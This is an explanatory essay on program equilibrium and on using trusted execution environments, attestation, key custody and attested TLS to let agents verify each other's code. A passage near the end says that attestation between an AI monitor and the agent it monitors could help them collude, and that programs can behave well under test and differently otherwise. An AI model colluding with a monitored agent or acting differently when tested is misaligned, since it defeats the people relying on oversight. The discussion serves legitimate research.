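# Trusted execution environments as a practical route to program equilibrium between agents

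## What is program equilibrium, and what does an enclave prove?

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which players submit programs that choose their moves, and each program can read the others' code before moving. In these games, self-interested players can sustain cooperation that they could not sustain in ordinary play. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot access, and it can prove to a remote party which code it is running.

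Enclaves address a practical gap in the theory of program equilibrium. Game theorists assume that each program sees the real code of its counterpart. This is hard to arrange between strangers on a network, because anyone can send one program and run another.

### Why both players defect

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs (Row's payoff stands first in each cell):

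| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector. Any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S create the same dilemma.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Column, so both defect and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

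### Letting programs play

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, kept the payoffs and changed what the players choose. Each player now submits a program, which takes the other player's program as input and outputs a move. Write run(p, q) for the move that program p outputs after reading program q. If Row submits p₁ and Column submits p₂, the moves are run(p₁, p₂) and run(p₂, p₁), and the payoffs U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) are the entries in the table for that pair of moves. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if, for every other program q,

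U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, q).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The definition requires every program to stop and output a move, whatever input it reads. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a small programming language without loops.

The simplest program that achieves cooperation is the clique program:

```
if counterpart_program == this_program:
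    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The comparison is between the programs' texts, character by character. Tennenholtz relies on an idea that goes back to von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

If both players submit the clique program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Row switches to any other program, Column's program defects because the texts differ. Row's payoff is then in the right-hand column of the table, which gives 0 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Row can't get 5, because that requires Column's program to cooperate. Switching therefore lowers Row's payoff from 3 to at most 1. The same holds for Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

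In the ordinary game, Row can defect without changing Column's move, but in the program game Column's move depends on Row's program, so changing that program also changes Column's move.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that two programs that ignore their input and play an equilibrium of the original game always form a program equilibrium too. If both players submit "always defect", neither can do better by switching programs alone.

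Tennenholtz named the concept, but the program is older. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called it MIRROR and imagined a tournament in which each player receives the opponent's program as data. Howard's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so with five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors, each MIRROR player scores 13 points and each defector 9. Howard also had to show that a program can recognise itself. It cannot simply contain a full copy of its own text, since that copy would need to contain another. Howard's solution, printed as a working BASIC listing, stores the first part of the program as data in the second part and checks both parts of the opponent's text against that stored string. A note at the end of the article credits R. P. McAfee with reaching the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper.

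Howard also saw the weakness. Adding a few extra spaces to the listing and adjusting the stored string to match produces a new self-recognising program that cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

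### How much cooperation programs can sustain

Tennenholtz's more general theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. It uses each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1, because a player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting and cannot get more than 1 if the counterpart defects. By the theorem, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that the players could obtain with some combination of independent strategies, including randomised ones, and that give every player at least their threat point. Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems, after a family of similar results about games that the same players play repeatedly.

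The proof extends the clique program to store an agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others use to punish that player. Each copy compares the text of the other programs with its own. If all match, it plays its agreed strategy, and if one differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted it.

The theorem is perhaps too permissive, since mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes it allows. For example, a program could have Column always cooperate while Row tosses a fair coin to choose between cooperating and defecting. Row would average 4 and Column 1.5, and this is also an equilibrium because Column would get only 1 by deviating. The theorem gives no basis for choosing the even outcome over the uneven one, and the players still have to agree on a program text before the programs run.

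*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, treats programs as one kind of commitment device, alongside lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements. It starts from the problem that conditional promises can conflict. If two shops each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The paper avoids this by letting each device respond only to the other device, never to the other player's final move. Each advertisement must therefore set a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place. Programs that read each other's source code meet this condition as long as they halt.

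For two players, the commitment folk theorem reaches payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem does not. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If both enter, each earns 1, and if neither does, both earn nothing. Firms that randomise independently will sometimes both enter and sometimes both stay out, so the best equal payoff under Tennenholtz's theorem is 25/9, or about 2.78 each.

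A shared lottery that lets exactly one firm enter gives each an average payoff of 5. Kalai and colleagues build that lottery into the devices. Each device carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines which firm enters. Neither firm can bias the draw as long as the other drew its number fairly. If the devices specify different bargains, each falls back on moves that hold the other firm to its threat point.

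### Proving and simulating

Identical text is a crude test, and later work replaced it with tests of behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so the condition holds, the proof exists, and they cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that gives up once it has tried every proof up to a set length. With a generous enough limit, it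 also cooperates with its copy. Such programs can recognise partners written quite differently from themselves, but somebody must be able to prove things about the counterpart, which may be impossible if it is a large neural network.

The other approach is to run the counterpart and see what it does. Two programs that both try this simulate each other forever, as Howard noticed. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε and otherwise do whatever the counterpart does against it. With ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations between two such programs stops after twenty runs on average. The last program run cooperates, so each program above it does too. An unconditional defector gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising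 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extend the method to more players and prove that simulation cannot reach every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

### What an enclave is

In Tennenholtz's setup, a single computer runs all the programs, so nobody can submit one program and run another. Agents running on their owners' separate machines lack that safeguard, and enclaves might provide it.

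The processor isolates an enclave by blocking other software from its memory and, in many designs, encrypting that memory (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The blocked software includes the machine's operating system and its hypervisor, which manages virtual machines. The host, who operates the machine, can stop the enclave but is not meant to be able to read or alter it. Intel SGX isolates a single process in this way, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system.

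A distant party cannot see any of this, so the hardware also takes a measurement, which is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the enclave's code and initial settings. Changing one byte of the code changes the hash. SGX keeps the measurement in a register called MRENCLAVE, and SEV-SNP reports a launch digest in a field called MEASUREMENT. TDX has five registers. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, MRTD covers the initial configuration and firmware, and the firmware can extend the other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, after launch. A checker that looks only at MRTD may therefore learn which firmware started the machine but nothing about the agent it later loaded.

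Intel's enclaves also carry a signer identity, derived from the developer's public key. It identifies the developer, so a checker that accepts any program from a given signer is trusting the developer instead of checking which program is running.

Remote attestation delivers the measurement to an outside checker as evidence, also called a quote. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence for SGX. The checker sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The enclave asks the processor for a report, which contains the measurement and a short piece of data that the enclave chooses. A quoting enclave on the same machine confirms that the report comes from that machine and signs it with a key that only the quoting enclave can use. The host then forwards the signed result to the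 checker.

An enclave can put a hash of any longer message in the field for chosen data, so the signature covers that message too. If the message includes the checker's nonce, the evidence cannot be an old recording. If it includes a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave, the checker has a way to address only that enclave. This is the first step in tying the evidence to a network connection.

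### What the checker compares, and whom it trusts

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what a checker must confirm: the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, the measurement matches a reference value that the checker trusts, and the nonce is fresh. If all of these hold, the checker knows that a genuine chip launched a particular piece of code. Somebody still has to read the code to find out whether it is any good.

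Anyone checking the certificate must trust the chip maker. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it, so a dishonest maker could produce evidence for an enclave that does not exist. The checker must also trust the chip to withstand attack, and in 2025 researchers published practical attacks that extract secrets from enclaves, given physical access to the machine.

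The verifier is the party that evaluates the evidence. An agent can do this itself with the chip maker's published certificates, or it can use an outside service. An outside service is convenient, but a dishonest one could approve anything.

The reference value looks like the weakest point in practice. Nobody can recover code from a hash, so someone has to compile the published source and check that it gives the same measurement. This requires a reproducible build, which yields bit-for-bit identical output every time. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried this on 115 enclave deployments. For 88 of them, the developers had not published both the source code and a reference value to compare it with. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced ten, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. They could not connect the measurement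 to any source code for the remaining 91% of the deployments.

The clique program avoids part of this difficulty because it compares the counterpart's measurement with its own, so an owner who has compiled the program personally needs no reference value from anyone else. But the other owner needs an identical binary, and can get it only by reproducing the build or by trusting a compiled file from the first owner.

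With these parts in place, the clique program needs only a small change. Each agent runs inside an enclave, requests evidence from its counterpart and checks it:

```
if verified_measurement(counterpart) == own_measurement:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The enclave can read its own measurement from a report that the processor makes, so it doesn't need Howard's trick with the stored string. If an owner loads a different program, the measurement changes and the counterpart defects. The owner's payoff then drops from 3 to at most 1, as in Tennenholtz's proof, provided that the move the enclave outputs is the one that takes effect.

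## Which assumptions of program equilibrium does attestation meet?

Tennenholtz's setup relies on a single computer in ways that are easy to overlook. The computer accepts both programs at the same moment, gives each one the other's text, runs each once to the end, and enters the two outputs as the players' moves. Nobody can interfere during this process. Two enclaves on machines with different owners have no such computer. The table divides the computer's role into six assumptions, only one of which attestation meets on its own.

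| Assumption | What attestation supplies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart's source is readable | A hash of the code | Met with extra machinery: published source and a repeatable build |
| The submitted program is the one that runs | A signed measurement of what the hardware loaded | Met, for whatever the measurement covers |
| Nobody changes the program after inspection | Nothing about events after launch | Met with extra machinery: no remote login, no remote settings, controlled updates |
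| The program's output is the move | Nothing | Met with key custody, but only for moves that need a key |
| The program runs once and to the end | Nothing | Unmet |
| Both players submit at the same moment | Nothing | Unmet, though the clique program can do without it |

### Readable source

In the program game, Column's program receives Row's code, while attestation evidence contains only a hash of the code, called the measurement. If Row publishes the source and the build is reproducible, others can compile the source and check that the measurement matches. Most enclave developers do not provide both, but the obstacles that Wilde and colleagues found were mostly mundane. The developers of one blockchain sign their SGX enclave with a private key, so no outsider can produce the same measurement. Enclave versions of two common server programs create a new certificate at every build, and the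 measurement covers the certificate. A Microsoft framework gave the right measurement once its developers revealed the name of the directory in which they had compiled it. Among the 84 non-academic projects, the researchers could reproduce three of the seven that used build tools designed for reproducibility, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. Ten of the twelve developers they interviewed said that they did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility. An owner who needs strangers to trust an agent's code would have more reason to make its build reproducible.

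An owner who can't make a build repeatable, or who wants to keep the source private, can compile the program inside an enclave. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the building enclave hashes the source and the build settings, compiles the program, measures the result and signs a statement linking the three values. *Kettle* (2026), which presents a similar system, notes that a reproducible build requires the least trust, while an attested build saves the checker from recompiling the program but requires trust in the builder's hardware as well. The checker must also recognise the building enclave's own measurement, so somebody still has to reproduce that enclave's image from public source.

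If the source stays private, the checker still has only a hash. A clique program can work with that, but FairBot can't, because it needs the source code to prove theorems about the program.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) comes closest to Tennenholtz's setup. Its method generates a family of programs that can each reconstruct the others' source code. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a running program reconstructs its peer's source code, rebuilds the peer's image bit for bit, and compares the resulting measurement with the peer's attestation evidence. If they match, the program has the full source code of what is running in the other enclave. This works only if the build is reproducible.

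### The program that runs

Attestation is best at catching a player who submits one program and runs another, because the switch changes the measurement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a chatbot's owner prove that a public safety filter processed a reply. The filter runs in a Nitro enclave, and the evidence includes a hash of the user's message and the reply. The researchers changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the evidence in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time. Producing the evidence took about a tenth of a second and checking it took about five milliseconds, but the enclave slowed the filter and the chatbot by 25% to 38%.

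Attestation covers only what the hardware measured. In this system, the owner's agent is private and loads after the measurement, so two owners with identical measurements may be running very different agents. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the measured program could let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. They suggest allowing only prompts to load after the measurement, since prompts can't execute.

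In a program game, attestation must cover any prompt that affects the move. If the measured program verifies its counterpart and then lets a language model choose the move from a private prompt, the two measurements will match even if one prompt contains an instruction to defect. The measured code must either determine the move itself or include a hash of the prompt in the evidence so that the counterpart can compare prompts too.

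Cloud machines have a similar gap lower in the software stack. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, from the processor up to system services and applications, and reports that cloud customers often get evidence about the platform and the launch but little about the code that runs after launch. An employee of the blockchain company Ritual gives examples in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum. On Microsoft's Azure, the main TDX register measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and a virtual security chip reports on the customer's system. Google signs its firmware but does not publish the source, so customers can identify the binary but cannot audit it.

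The chip's own firmware is also closed, and this is unavoidable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) used an enclave to run a Google DeepMind model on a benchmark whose owners wanted to keep it secret. The paper accepts the closed firmware because anyone using these enclaves must already trust the chip maker. It adds that every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim, and that a checker can refuse versions below a minimum.

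### Changes after inspection

Column's enclave inspects Row's program shortly before depending on it, and the program could change in between. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that measurements cover the initial software and configuration. They therefore leave out anything that happens after launch. For example, Trask and colleagues explain that if the enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator can log in and rewrite the code after the other side has received the signed hash.

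Remote settings cause the same problem and are harder to notice. A program might fetch its list of acceptable partners from its owner's server, or even a switch that decides whether it cooperates. Its measurement stays the same whatever the server sends. Fresh evidence just before the move helps only if the program records each change in a runtime register like those of TDX. Otherwise, the evidence describes the same launch as before.

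The solution is mostly to remove features. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system without keyboard, screen or remote login, and applications that can send out very little data. A clique program is small enough to need no settings, so its owner can update it only by launching a new version, which has a new measurement.

Agents that run for months will need updates, so their owners must decide who can approve them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI chips, would let a device accept an update only if k of n parties approve it. Two owners could use this rule with k = n = 2, so that neither could change a program alone. They would also have to protect the rule itself, since an update can change how the device accepts later updates.

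A transparency log is a weaker safeguard. An operator can add entries to it, but readers can detect any deletion. The operator might still show different histories to different readers, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes two defences, outside witnesses who compare copies or an enclave that maintains the log. The log also omits anything that the system writing to it fails to record. In a one-shot game, Column gains nothing from learning about a change after moving, so the log helps only if Row's program must record a change before it takes effect and Column reads the log before moving.

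### Control of the move

Program equilibrium assumes that a program's output is the move, but an enclave outputs only a message, and some action in the world has to follow from it.

Suppose Row and Column have each agreed to pay into a joint purchase. Row's enclave runs the clique program, sends genuine evidence and outputs "cooperate". But Row also has the key to the enclave's wallet on a laptop, and empties the wallet before the enclave can pay. Column gets 0 even though its enclave checked everything correctly.

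Key custody prevents this by keeping the only copy of the key inside the enclave. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, call the technique key encumbrance and built a working wallet that uses it. The enclave generates the key, so no person sees it, and applies a policy to every request for a signature. The policy is a function Γ(P, m, st) of the person asking, the message and the current state, and the wallet signs only if the function returns 1. For a clique program, the policy would return 1 for the agreed payment once the counterpart's evidence has passed, and 0 for everything else, including any request from the owner. A second function, β, determines who may change the policy, and it should allow nobody to do so until the game is over.

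The key has to be generated inside the enclave, because if an owner imports an existing key, nobody can show that the owner kept no copy. *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, from the Ethereum trading infrastructure company Flashbots, makes the general point that nobody can control how people use a secret they already know. The usual alternative to hardware is to split the key among several parties, which works only if enough of them are honest.

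*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (Hauser, 2026) proves that on ledgers where the holder of an account's key has the final say over its assets, such as Ethereum, no protocol can bind the future use of an asset unless it takes custody or the owner cooperates when the time comes. The paper also constructs a different type of ledger, on which a protocol can enforce an agreed claim without the owner's key. On existing account-based ledgers, enforcing the commitment without relying on the owner's later cooperation requires some form of custody, and an enclave is one way to provide it without trusting a person.

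Austgen and colleagues present their wallet mainly as a threat, because it also lets people sell votes, rent out accounts and transfer tokens that they are supposed to hold. As a countermeasure, they discuss a proof of "complete knowledge", which shows that a single party knows the key and can use it without restriction. A service that required this proof would also exclude agents that use key custody to make honest commitments.

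Accounts with passwords are harder to hand over than wallets. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how a team gave a program called TEE_HEE sole control of a wallet and a Twitter account. The wallet was simple, since the enclave generated the key and never released it. For the Twitter account, the program opened a browser inside the enclave, logged in to an email account, checked that it had no recovery options and set a new password. It then changed the Twitter password, linked the Twitter account to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The program produced evidence only after these steps, with the account's name in the field for chosen data, so evidence naming the account could not exist until the program had taken over.

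By design, the program also revealed the credentials to its human administrator after seven days, so anyone relying on its commitments would have had to finish by then. Twitter could presumably have returned the account to a person sooner.

Even an enclave with perfect custody of its keys controls only the moves that need a key or a password. It can sign a payment, but it can't make its owner ship a parcel or keep a trade secret.

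### Stopping and timing

Every program in Tennenholtz's game runs until it outputs a move, but a host can switch an enclave off before it does. Trask and colleagues identify this as the host's one special privilege, and it matters considerably in a one-shot dilemma. If cooperating means making a payment, Row's host can wait for Column's payment to arrive and then cut the power before Row's enclave pays. This is in effect defection, and it raises Row's payoff from 3 to 5. Key custody doesn't help, because the host can prevent a signature without a key. A host may also be able to restart an enclave from an earlier state or run several copies of it.

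The assumption that players submit their programs simultaneously matters less. If Row learns that Column has already committed to the clique program, Row's best reply is still to submit the same program, since it earns 3 and anything else earns at most 1. But the order can matter when a player uses the first move to demand an uneven bargain.

### How much false evidence can cooperation survive?

All of this assumes that the evidence is genuine. The calculation below illustrates what happens when it may be false, using the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It is not a result from the literature.

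Suppose Column runs the clique program. Row runs "always defect" and presents false evidence with the clique program's measurement, which passes Column's check with probability q. If it passes, Column cooperates and Row gets 5. If it fails, both defect and Row gets 1. Row's average payoff is

5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Running the clique program honestly earns 3, so cooperation survives while 1 + 4q ≤ 3, or q ≤ 1/2. With general payoffs, the limit is (R − P)/(T − P), which falls as T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, rises. If T were 21 instead of 5, the limit would be 1/10.

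Physical attacks published in 2025 make q greater than zero. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks used about $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys and forge evidence that passed Intel's standard verification. A software update is unlikely to bring q back down. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Column also can't tell from ordinary TDX evidence whether Row's machine is in a guarded data centre or Row's basement.

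An attacker who has extracted a signing key can forge evidence repeatedly until the chip maker revokes the key, so in practice q is probably close to 1 for a few players and close to 0 for everyone else. An honest player's decision therefore depends on the share p of counterparts who can forge at will. The clique program earns 3 against an honest copy and 0 against a forger, for an average of 3(1 − p). Always defecting, without forged evidence, earns 1 against everyone. Running the clique program is at least as good when 3(1 − p) ≥ 1, or p ≤ 2/3, which means Column needs to be only one-third sure that matching evidence is genuine.

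If forgeries pass with probability q < 1, the clique program catches the rest and earns 1 in those games. Its average payoff becomes 3(1 − p) + p(1 − q), and the limit on p rises to 2/(2 + q), which is 0.8 when q is one half.

p may rise, even if it is now well below these limits. A forger whose evidence always passes earns 5 against honest players and 1 against other forgers. Its average of 5 − 4p is higher than the honest player's 3 − 3p at every value of p. If one unit of payoff is worth $100 and nearly everyone else is honest, forging earns an extra $200 per game, so $1,000 of equipment pays for itself after five games. Cooperation would then depend on factors outside the payoff table: how hard it is to get physical access to a suitable machine, how quickly the chip maker revokes stolen keys, and how little is at stake in each game.

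### What belief does a bare hash support?

Duclaux and colleagues extend program equilibrium to cases where a program has only partial information about its counterpart. Each program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the set Σ of programs the counterpart might have submitted. When Row submits p₁, a transparency map τ₂ determines the belief τ₂(p₁) that Column's program receives, and τ₁ does the same for Row's program. Row's move is then run(p₁, τ₁(p₂)), and Column's is run(p₂, τ₂(p₁)). A pair of programs is a τ-program equilibrium if neither player can gain by unilaterally switching programs.

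If every belief assigns probability 1 to the program the counterpart submitted, this is Tennenholtz's game. If the belief is the same whatever the counterpart submits, the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether a player can change behaviour without changing the counterpart's belief. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program they might submit, every belief it might receive and every move they might want, another program makes that move on that belief and produces the same belief in the counterpart as the original program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria lead only to the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Row can switch to a program that makes the best move against Column's current move, and Column's program will still make the same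 move because it receives the same belief. Row's equilibrium program must therefore already make Row's best move, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.

Their experiments used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs. Two always make the same move, four simulate the counterpart, and two search for proofs, including the length-limited FairBot. To see which equilibria a population reaches, they started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs and let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

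The researchers then gave each program a noisy signal of its counterpart's identity. In the behavioural version, a program is likely to confuse counterparts that act alike, and in the syntactic version, counterparts whose code looks alike. The transparency level t, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes. The experiment covered 101 values of t. Each program also has a caution level α, and cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to counterparts with which it would cooperate. The table shows the lowest t at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

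| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection except in three narrow ranges, where they kept cycling and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%.

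The thresholds come from a small library of eight hand-picked programs. They also depend on the answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which was assumed by convention and affects the outcomes of two pairings. If the opposite answer is correct, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues consider safety schemes in which AI agents debate or monitor one another. In these schemes, cooperation between the agents is collusion against the people relying on them. More transparency made this collusion easier in the paper, so attestation between a monitor and the agent it monitors could also help the two collude.

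Where a bare hash falls on this scale depends on whether Column's program has it on a list of known programs and their measurements. If it does, Column can be certain which program Row is running, because two different programs practically never share a hash. If the hash is not on the list, Column's belief has to spread over every unlisted program, and is the same whichever of them Row is running. Row could therefore swap an unlisted program that cooperates for one that defects without changing Column's belief, so a program that cooperates with unknown measurements is open to exploitation.

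The clique program avoids this because its list contains only its own measurement. If a player switches from it to another program, the counterpart sees a different hash, so the theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't apply and cooperation remains possible.

An unknown measurement might still gain a reputation, since the same hash means the same launched code. But past good behaviour is weak evidence of future behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave well on every input in a test and differently on any other, so tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

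The theorem also shows why key custody matters. An owner who keeps a copy of the key can deviate undetected even if all the code is public. Row can submit a clique program that anyone can read and rebuild, then make either move from outside the enclave without changing Column's belief. If both owners can do this, mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome.

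## How do two enclaves verify each other over a network?

The clique program checks its counterpart with one function call, `verified_measurement(counterpart)`, but over a network that call requires a whole protocol. An enclave relies on its host to carry every message, and in a program game the host may belong to a player who would gain by cheating. Each enclave therefore needs an encrypted channel that ends inside the other enclave, and proof that the evidence it receives describes the program at the other end of that channel.

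TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, can supply the channel. A TLS certificate identifies who controls the server's key, but a server can still present a valid certificate after an attacker has replaced its software. Attested TLS adds evidence about the software. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires a guarantee that the channel ends inside the enclave. Most of the difficulties below come from trying to provide that guarantee.

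### Who checks the evidence

The standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's technical standards body. It describes the Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture, which has three main roles. The attester produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy, which specifies acceptable measurements and trusted certificates, and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to decide what to do. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) applies these roles to encrypted connections. When two agents attest to each other, each is both an attester and a relying party.

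Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, Column receives Row's evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, Row sends its evidence to a verifier beforehand and shows Column the signed result. Row can show the same result to many counterparts until it expires, but the result may describe an earlier state of Row's enclave. Ritz and colleagues therefore require a relying party (here, Column) that wants fresh results to reject any result the verifier has not tied to the current connection.

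The background-check model seems to suit a clique program better, with the verifier compiled into the program. The measurement then covers the checking rules, so Row can tell from Column's measurement how strictly Column checks. An outside verifier's rules are not in the measurement, which creates the same problem as remote settings. The outside verifier also learns which two agents are dealing with each other, and when. A built-in verifier still needs the chip maker's current list of revoked keys. The host could withhold a new list, so the program should refuse to play if its list is old.

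### A mutual handshake, message by message

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) describes how both sides can attest within a single TLS handshake. The steps below follow the August 2026 draft. Row's enclave is the client, Column's is the server, and each checks the other's attestation itself.

1. Each enclave generates an identity key pair and keeps the private half inside.
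2. Row sends a ClientHello message containing a fresh random number, the public half of a one-time key, and the types of evidence that Row can check and supply.
3. Column replies with a ServerHello containing its own random number and one-time public key. Each side combines its one-time private key with the other's public key to compute the same secret, in what cryptographers call a Diffie–Hellman exchange. They encrypt the rest of the handshake with keys derived from this secret.
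4. Column's enclave computes a binder, a short value that depends on both Hello messages and Column's identity key. The hardware signs evidence that contains the binder. Column sends this evidence with its certificate, asks Row for the same, and signs the handshake so far with its identity key.
5. Row computes the same binder and compares it with the one in the evidence. It also checks the measurement, the chip maker's certificates and the identity key's signature on the handshake. If any check fails, Row aborts.
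6. Row computes a binder from the two Hello messages and its own identity key, then sends its evidence, certificate and signature.
7. Column makes the same checks. If they pass, the agents can start to play.

The binders work as follows, where KDF is the standard TLS function for deriving one value from another:

```
base            = KDF("attestation base", hash(ClientHello ... ServerHello))
Row's binder    = KDF(base, hash(Row's public key))
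Column's binder = KDF(base, hash(Column's public key))
```

Both enclaves put fresh random numbers and one-time keys in the Hello messages, so neither can predict the base or make it repeat. Old evidence therefore fails the check in step 5. Including the identity key links the evidence to whoever signed the handshake.

Two enclaves running the same clique program have the same measurement, so if an attacker sent Column's own evidence back to it, the measurement would match. To prevent this, Ritz and colleagues require a different binder for each direction. In the formula above, the binders differ because the identity keys differ. The attacker also can't sign the handshake without Column's private key.

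TLS lets a server send application data before the client has authenticated, so Column's program must hold back its move until step 7. Row finishes step 6 without knowing whether Column has accepted its evidence, so Row's program should also wait for a confirmation. Column also reveals its measurement before Row has proved anything.

As Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge, the protocol alone shows only that the enclave has the identity key. As with a wallet key, the counterpart has to confirm from the source code that the program generates the key inside the enclave and never releases it. The program must also prevent its owner from obtaining evidence that contains data the owner chose, since the owner could then attach the enclave's measurement to any connection.

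### Before, during or after the handshake

The design above attests during the handshake. Intel's RA-TLS is older and simpler, and Sardar (2025) classifies it as attestation before the handshake. The enclave generates a key pair, obtains evidence containing a hash of the public key, and puts the evidence in a self-signed certificate, which it can then use in ordinary TLS handshakes. In the mutual case, each side presents such a certificate. RA-TLS adds no round trips and lets the enclave reuse its evidence. But the evidence is tied only to a key and contains nothing from the counterpart, so it may be old.

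Attestation during the handshake also adds no round trips, because the evidence travels in messages that mutual TLS already uses. The handshake takes longer, though, because each side must produce and check evidence before it finishes, and consulting an outside verifier adds another exchange. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this design is easier to use securely because a single component handles the whole process, applications need little or no change, and each side has verified the other by the time the connection opens.

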